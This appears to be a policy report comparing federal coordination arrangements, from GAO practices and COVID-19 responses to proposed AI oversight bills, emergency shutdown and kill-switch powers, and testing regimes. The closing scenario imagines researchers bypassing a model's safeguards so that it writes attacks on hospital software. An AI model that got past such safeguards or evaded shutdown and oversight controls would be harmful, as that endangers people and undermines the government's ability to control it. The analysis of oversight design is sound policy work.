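One pattern in those cases suggests a drawback to strong coordination. SLDinfo's *The US National Security System* (2012) reports that presidents were especially likely to exclude the State Department when they had a strong national security adviser, such as Henry Kissinger during the opening to China. Excluding a department saves the time needed to consult it, especially if its own bureaus disagree, as State's often did over China, but it also deprives the president of what the department knows.

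### GAO's eight practices

GAO has studied collaboration between federal agencies for about two decades. GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2023) sets out eight practices:

- Define common outcomes.
- Ensure accountability, for instance by tracking progress.
- Bridge the agencies' different cultures.
- Identify a leader and sustain the leadership.
- Clarify roles and how the group makes decisions.
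- Include the relevant participants.
- Pool staff, money and information.
- Put agreements in writing and keep them up to date.

GAO started from its 2012 list of practices and checked it against recent research and the views of nine specialists and six senior executives who had won a presidential award. It then looked for examples in 58 of its past reports, chosen from 224. The examples included failures as well as successes, which was an improvement on the 2014 review. Still, auditors who already know that a program failed can usually find a missing practice to explain it. GAO did not compare how fast agencies worked with and without the practices, so the list is best read as advice from experienced people.

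GAO also says little about whether a coordinator works better than the alternatives. Its summary of the practices mentions a coordinator appointed by the president as one of several mechanisms, including task forces and shared offices. Its earlier inventory of mechanisms does not rank them, though it drew on more than 300 past reports, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Key Features of Cross-Agency Collaborative Mechanisms*.

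Another of its reviews, *Dodd-Frank Regulations*, found that financial regulators had coordinated on new rules as the law required. This finding concerns compliance and does not show how quickly the regulators met the requirement.

### How long joint rules take

Data on time are better for federal regulations because agencies publish the dates. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Rulemaking Process Really a Quagmire?* (2013) describes a study of agencies' published plans since 1983. Half of all rules took 12 months or less from the announced draft to the final version, and the average was 18 months. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cites longer times from the advocacy group Public Citizen, about two and a half years for rules with large economic effects and almost four years at the EPA. Public Citizen measures from an earlier point, when an agency first lists a rule on its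 agenda, and counts only the most important rules.

No study seems to compare joint rules with rules from a single agency, and individual examples conflict. American Banker's *Would snooze you lose provisions get agencies to finish rules* discusses a rule on executive pay in finance that several regulators must issue together. Congress ordered it in 2010, and in 2024 some of the regulators were proposing it for the third time. By contrast, the joint rule on car emissions and fuel economy that Freeman and Rossi present as a model took under seven months from its proposal in September 2009 to its final version in April 2010. President Obama had announced a deal with the carmakers before the agencies proposed it, and the highway safety agency had a legal deadline. In both cases, agreement on the policy probably mattered more than the number of agencies.

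A larger comparison would have the same problem as studies of czars. Legal Planet reports that rules take over four years on average when the agency starts by publishing a notice asking for comments. The notice may slow the work, or agencies may issue one mainly for rules that are already complicated or contentious. Joint rules might likewise be slow because Congress tends to divide authority over contentious subjects.

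Two findings about single agencies suggest that faster rulemaking may produce weaker rules. Carrigan and Mills (2019), in *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review*, examined the staff who worked on economically significant rules proposed over four years. Agencies that closely involved more kinds of staff finished sooner, which fits the idea that working together from the start is quicker than passing a draft around for approval. But courts appeared more likely to overturn rules that agencies finished faster. The R Street Institute (2018) found a similar trade-off in research on deadlines, which are associated with somewhat faster rules but poorer analysis.

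### Central and regional governments during COVID-19

Most of the quantitative research on centralization and speed comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. It compares countries whose national government holds most of the power with countries where regional governments hold more of it. These comparisons are only indirect evidence about federal agencies, since the president can give orders to most agency heads but not to state governors.

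*Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences* (Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit, 2021) covers up to 31 European countries until April 1, 2020. It measures how quickly governments closed schools or imposed lockdowns, both by the number of confirmed cases at the time and by the number of days since the first case. Countries with powerful regions acted later on average, as did countries with more effective governments and higher scores for health security. Countries with a separate health ministry acted earlier. In one model, they closed schools at about 60 percent fewer cases than other countries, although the margin of error was wide. A separate ministry is a specialized body rather than a coordinator, so this result supports clear responsibility for one subject as much as central control.

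Coalition governments, minority governments and two-chamber parliaments were not significantly slower. Toshkov and colleagues suggest that prime ministers and their inner circles took over the decisions early and bypassed the usual negotiations. If so, requiring many agreements matters less in an emergency, at least when someone has the power to set those requirements aside.

These are correlations, as Toshkov and colleagues note. They tested more than 20 factors on very few countries, so one or two could look important by chance. However, other research supports the result on regions. Tselios (2024), in *The Timing of Implementation of COVID-19 Lockdown Policies*, used international data and also found that more decentralized countries started containment later, as did larger and more densely populated ones.

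Fear may explain how quickly governments responded to COVID-19 as much as their organization does. In a study of 124 countries, *Containing the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Siedschlag and Yan (2020) found that governments with weaker health systems and older populations tended to start lockdown measures sooner. Governments that trusted their hospitals to cope may have waited longer. The study did not test the effect of centralization. In *The Politics of Covid-19 Containment Policies in Europe*, Plümper and Neumayer write that political science theories have done very little to explain how European democracies first responded.

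Some studies that seem to be about speed measure something else. *Qualitative comparative analysis of policies implemented by 26 European countries* links concentrated political power to whether governments imposed lockdowns, not to how quickly they did. Kuhn and Morlino (2021), in *Decentralisation in Times of Crisis*, measured conflict and found less of it in Germany than in Italy, although Germany is more decentralized. *COVID-19 and Territorial Policy Dynamics in Western Europe* describes Germany's national government as a mediator between the states, while attempts to centralize in Italy and Spain met growing resistance.

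*Policy performance in crisis* (Shafi and Mallinson, 2025) compared Covid-19 cases and deaths in 80 countries during 2020 and concluded that federal countries did worse. But it reports 351 deaths per thousand people in the United States, which would be more than a third of the population. The figure matches the country's total of about 351,000 deaths. If the statistical models also use totals instead of rates, the result may mostly reflect population size, because large countries have more deaths and are more often federal.

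A central government also has to choose well. *Preventing COVID-19 Fatalities* (2020) estimates that a federal stay-at-home order from March 19 to June 9, 2020, could have prevented close to 130,000 American deaths. In this model, the federal government gains by copying the states that moved first. Without independent states, it would have had no example to copy, and copying the slowest states could have done harm. Central control can also keep bad news from reaching top officials. *Application of the Policy Regime Framework to understand COVID-19 policy response* cites research that attributes China's poor early warning to its strict hierarchy.

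Kleider and Toubeau classified the responses of 13 countries in each of four periods of 2020 as coordination between national and regional governments, control by the national government, or separate action by regions. Severe outbreaks drove both coordination and central control, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. A country that centralizes because its outbreak is severe may then have many deaths that centralization did not cause. Formal institutions that gave regions a share in national decisions helped coordination, but coordination broke down where the parties in power disagreed about public health measures. The study did not measure how quickly governments responded.

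### Conditions for success

The evidence fairly consistently suggests that coordinators benefit from legal authority. The most effective network in Provan and Milward's study had a funder with direct control, decentralized countries were slower to act in the pandemic, and Thad Allen needed a second appointment after Katrina before he could direct other agencies. Germany's experience suggests that mediation can work without such authority if the governments involved are used to it.

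The studies seem to disagree about whether money helps. It helped the mental health networks and Operation Warp Speed, but richer European countries were slower to impose restrictions. This may be because money helps people carry out a decision but does not make them decide sooner, and may even make a problem look less urgent.

The evidence on preparation is also mixed. Toshkov and colleagues found no sign that countries with more recent pandemic plans acted faster, but responders to the Oklahoma City bombing said their earlier joint exercise had helped. A written plan may be a poor measure of whether people have practiced together, and none of the larger studies counted exercises.

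A leader's standing with the president probably matters, but the evidence comes from individual cases such as Ron Klain's. None of the comparative studies measured it.

A familiar task also seems easier to coordinate than a new one. The political scientist Arjen Boin argued in 2019 that centralization and coordination are almost impossible in crises that cross borders and policy fields. But in *Organizational synthesis in transboundary crises*, Moorkamp, Torenvlied and Kramer re-examined three such cases, including a Dutch military mission in Afghanistan, and concluded that leaders can combine central direction with freedom for those in the field. Their evidence, like Boin's, comes from a few cases.

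### How strong is the support for each claim?

In the table, "strong" means that several studies compared work with and without a coordinator and measured the result directly, but no claim meets that standard. "Moderate" means that comparisons of several cases point the same way but measure something slightly different. "Weak" means that the evidence comes mainly from single cases or participants' opinions.

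| Claim | Best support | Main problem | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coordinator speeds decisions | Toshkov and colleagues and Tselios found that centralized countries acted earlier in the pandemic | They compared national and regional power, not agencies with and without a coordinator | Weak to moderate |
| A coordinator speeds delivery | Operation Warp Speed helped vaccine makers get equipment and staff | Its leaders controlled money and contracts, which most coordinators do not | Weak |
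| A coordinator reduces duplication | GAO recommends clear roles and written agreements | Hardly anyone has measured duplication before and after an appointment | Weak |
| A coordinator improves quality | Clients did best in Provan and Milward's most centralized network | The network was permanent and had other advantages; faster rules fared worse in court | Moderate for permanent services, weak for crises |

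## What arrangements have been proposed for AI, and what would each fix?

Most proposals for AI would give someone more legal authority, which coordinators in past crises often lacked, but they differ on who would get it. One would strengthen the White House cyber office, and several bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Other options are to name a lead agency for each danger or to give officials emergency powers milder than a shutdown. Each would clarify someone's role and remove some delay, but would also create a new risk.

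### A stronger national cyber director

Frazier, who traced how the US Trade Representative gained its powers, proposed that Congress give ONCD "primary responsibility" in law too. This would clarify the director's role. In June 2026, Cairncross and Bessent could each cite the executive order to claim the lead. A statute naming the director would have taken precedence over the order and probably ended the dispute sooner, and developers would have known which office to contact.

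But the phrase would do less for ONCD than it did for the trade office, which runs its own negotiations. ONCD has no power over companies, so the director would still need the Commerce Department to restrict a model and the developer's consent to test one. A cyber office would also be an odd choice to lead the response if the danger were a model that helps people design biological viruses.

The new risk is that coordination would depend on one official's standing with the president. If Congress had made this change a year ago, the legal lead on AI security would now be Jay Clayton, who is looking after ONCD alongside two other jobs.

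The White House can move quickly without a statute. In early December, Clayton's White House task force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). No bill before Congress would take effect so quickly. But no federal law obliges developers to comply, and the next president could drop the requirement.

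### Three bills for a regulator in the Commerce Department

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. In September it was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Trahan released a revised version in November, which Obernolte has not yet formally supported. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, published on December 2 by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy.

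These bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes them in the next few weeks. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both houses, but President Trump could veto any that pass.

| | Who tests | Who can block a model | When the powers would begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private organizations that the Commerce Department licenses | The commerce secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent (July text) | Emergency orders apparently at once; rules for the private testers within 180 days (July text) |
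| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | A Commerce Department regulator, which must approve each advanced model before release | Not before the department has set up the regulator |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The commerce secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |

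The July text of the FRONTIER Act is the most detailed proposal on emergencies. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. This power would fill the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed, because it covers models that a company never releases. The secretary would have to find an imminent risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, so a restriction could last 135 days before the secretary needed a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. After the hearing, the developer could go to court.

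That version would make the commerce secretary the only federal official who could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. The secretary's role would be very clear, but nobody else in the federal government could step in if the secretary refused to act. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) defended an earlier draft by arguing that state attorneys general would share enforcement, so the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". However, the states' share covered reporting, audits and verification, and the July summary gives them no part in emergency orders.

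The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July text, would use private testers to address the shortage of experts in government. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed organization to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary. It would lose its license if models it had verified fell short, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. That would discourage testers from pleasing the companies that hire them. But testers would also have to decide whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which is as much a political judgment as a technical one.

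Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that this private market would take years to set up, while the July bill would have blocked new state laws immediately. It also objected that developers would still decide whether to release seriously dangerous models. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Trahan's revision addresses the objection about state laws by setting only a minimum standard, and it adds AI that improves itself as a category of catastrophic risk. The revision still contains no binding federal safety standards.

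The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, requiring models to meet government safety standards and making developers liable if their models harmed outsiders through unintended actions. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require human oversight of their development, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes the emergency power as "targeted" and promises companies due process.

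The bill's main weakness is that most of it would not take effect until 18 months after signing, which would be December 2028 if Trump signed it in June 2027. In the meantime, the commerce secretary could halt a model before the resident evaluators and safety standards meant to inform that decision were in place. Officials would have a stronger legal basis for acting than they had against Anthropic in June, but they might not have better evidence.

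The MONITOR Act would at least give a developer its answer before release. *Check Before Launch*, from the center-left think tank Third Way, defends mandatory vetting by comparing AI with cars, medicines and nuclear energy, all of which the government checks first. But a slow regulator would also hold up safe models. To avoid this, OpenAI has proposed that CAISI be required to evaluate each model but have no power to block it, and that the developer be allowed to go ahead if CAISI misses a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the strength of such a rule depends on CAISI's capacity to finish on time. If the office were understaffed, models could be released without a finished evaluation under OpenAI's plan, and would be delayed under a licensing system.

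### Anthropic's draft and the choice of department

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The casualty and damage thresholds are close to those in the FRONTIER Act. But The Next Web reported that the government would have to prove the danger in court before it could block a model. The draft would also override some state laws.

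This would clarify the judge's role more than any agency's. It would protect a company from the kind of letter Anthropic received in June, but would take time in court. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. That depends on whether the June letter was lawful, which is doubtful. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies".

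Lawmakers have disagreed about whether to put an AI regulator in the Commerce Department. In 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing in the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A bill in the previous Congress, the U.S. Senate's *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would have put a review office in the Commerce Department, but it lapsed. The Energy Department has the weapons scientists and secure computers, while the Commerce Department has the relationships with developers.

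### A lead agency for each danger

Congress or the president could instead keep the existing agencies and choose one in advance to lead the response to each kind of danger. There seems to be no detailed public plan of this kind for AI, but parts of one exist. NSM-25 divided AI testing among agencies by type of danger, and PPD-41 assigns agencies their roles in responding to a cyberattack. A combined plan might put CISA in charge of attacks on computer systems, HHS in charge of biological threats and the Energy Department in charge of nuclear ones. These agencies already know many of the hospitals, laboratories and utilities they would have to call. Models that act on their own are harder to assign to an agency. CAISI probably knows the most about them but is too small to run a response.

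Such a plan would save the time that agencies otherwise spend arguing over who leads, as USAID and CDC did over Ebola in 2014.

Exercises would show where a plan is unclear, but they would help only if someone corrected it. Exercises held before Katrina and COVID-19 exposed confusion over federal roles, and the confusion remained when the disasters came. An AI plan would therefore need an office with the duty and power to fix such faults by a set date.

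The new risk is that agencies will argue about which kind of danger they face. Commerce's letter to Anthropic cited foreign military intelligence, while officials spoke publicly about a flaw that helped with hacking, so two agencies could each have claimed the lead. A default leader for the first day would avoid some of these disputes. Even a clear plan would not let any agency order a developer to contain a model unless Congress also passed a new law.

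### Powers short of a shutdown

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argued that the government had only blunt tools in June. He wants Congress to create an agency to review the security of AI models, with emergency powers in proportion to the danger. He also wants the agency to have enough money and protection against capture by industry, and he wants allies eventually to recognize each other's reviews.

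The lightest power might be an order to warn customers or repair a flaw by a deadline. Stronger orders could turn off one function or limit a model to vetted users, and a full shutdown would be the last step. Commerce took two weeks to reach a middle option in June, when it let trusted partners use Mythos again. The July text of the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary restrict a model without suspending it and gives the developer a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. Congress could therefore grant graduated powers without creating a separate agency.

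A calculation with invented numbers shows what a middle option changes. Suppose a flaw does 500 units of harm a day if it is as serious as reported, and none if it isn't. A shutdown stops all of that harm but does 100 units of harm a day to users. Turning off one function stops 60 percent of the harm from the flaw and does 10 units a day to users. Let p be the probability that the report is right.

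| Action | Expected daily cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 500p |
| Turn off one function | 10 + 200p |
| Shut down the model | 100 |

If officials can only do nothing or shut the model down, they should shut it down once p exceeds 20 percent. If they can also turn off just the function, they should do that once p exceeds about 3 percent and shut the model down only above 45 percent. With this added option, they would act earlier on weak evidence and order fewer shutdowns.

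The risk, based on the same numbers, is that officials would intervene in many more cases that turned out to be harmless. A mild order also attracts less attention, so a president could more easily use it to hurt a company he disliked. The Center for American Progress would therefore tie any temporary power over models to mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

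Other lawmakers have focused on shutting models down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act after the July break-in. Lieu's office noted that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. In October Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also backed a kill switch for models that go rogue, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). A guaranteed way to turn a model off would be useful under any of these designs, but officials would still need rules for when to use it.

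### Capture, secrecy and staffing

A single regulator may come to serve the companies it oversees, or the president who appoints its head. Rasser replied that the government is already open to such capture, because in June one company's unvalidated claims about a competitor's product led to a shutdown. He overstates this a little, since the company, Amazon, is also an investor in the competitor, Anthropic, and officials said that NSA had checked Amazon's findings. But nobody outside the government could see that check, and a formal review would have produced a record for a court or Congress to examine. How well a new regulator is protected from capture depends on the details of the law. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary alone would appoint the new under secretary for AI security, without the Senate confirmation required for the under secretary who runs BIS.

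Secrecy makes capture harder to detect, and there would be most secrecy if an intelligence agency were in charge. The Center for American Progress warned that, under the present unpublished rules, an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. None of the three bills puts an intelligence agency in charge, but a Commerce Department regulator would still need the NSA for classified tests, so some of the evidence behind its decisions would remain secret.

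Staffing is the most practical objection. People with new doctorates often earn twice the usual federal pay cap when they join AI companies, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. The federation proposes a government-funded, contractor-run laboratory, which could pay more. Recent laboratories of this type took about 18 months to establish. CAISI's budget is also a problem. ABC News put it at $10 million and Third Way at $15 million, which Third Way still judged too small for systematic testing. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a LessWrong forum essay, makes a similar complaint about that bill.

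Supporters of the FRONTIER Act want the government to avoid much of this hiring. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the bill for using the industry's specialists and leaving the Commerce Department to license them and intervene only in an emergency. But the July text requires private testers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, where most of the specialists work, so the testers may find recruiting almost as hard as the government does.

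Some would rather keep the voluntary system because it is quick. On June 26 OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners, and twelve days later Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. A licensing office would find it hard to match that speed. Yet nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to do to get approval, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments cover only what companies allow. The OpenAI case is also poor evidence that voluntary systems work quickly, because the government had forced Anthropic's models offline two weeks before OpenAI agreed.

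### One flaw under each design

Suppose that on a Monday researchers tell officials and the developer how to get past the safeguards of a popular model. In their tests, the model wrote working attacks on hospital software once they had bypassed its safeguards. As far as anyone knows, no criminal has found the method yet.

| Design | Who decides about the model | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| The government's approach in June 2026 | The commerce secretary, after informal talks | About a day |
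| ONCD with primary responsibility | The director sets the government's position; the developer or the commerce secretary has to act on it | The same day, if the president backs the director |
| Lead agency for each danger | The developer; CISA warns hospitals | Warnings within hours; no deadline for the developer |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The commerce secretary | The same day if the danger is urgent enough; otherwise after notice and a chance to fix the flaw |
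| MONITOR Act | The Commerce Department regulator | As fast as it can suspend an approval it has already given |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The commerce secretary | Possibly the same day |
| Anthropic's draft | A court | Up to 72 hours for an evaluator's report once its assessment is finished, plus the time in court |
| Graduated powers | The review agency | Perhaps hours for a mild order, longer for a shutdown |

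The earliest possible decision comes at about the same time in most rows, and officials already acted that quickly in June, when they decided in about a day. A new law would therefore save little time on the first decision. It would have more effect on what evidence officials need and when the restriction ends. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to state the conditions for lifting the order, so the developer's engineers could start work on them that evening. Anthropic had to negotiate for 18 days, partly because Lutnick's first letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

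The SAFE AI Act would probably produce evidence fastest, once its main provisions were in force. Government evaluators inside the company could try the method on Monday afternoon, then test it on other models to see whether this model was unusually dangerous. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators assess developers only periodically, so a flaw that outsiders find between assessments might go unexamined until a special assessment.

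If the flaw instead helped people make a biological virus, ONCD's claim to lead would be weak, and HHS would replace CISA as the lead agency under a lead agency plan. The commerce secretary would still decide under the FRONTIER and SAFE bills.

If the developer had kept the model on its own computers, the June approach would apply only to foreign employees' access to it, and a license requirement for releasing models would not apply. The FRONTIER Act's July text covers internal use, and the SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use. But someone inside the company would first have to notice the flaw and report it.
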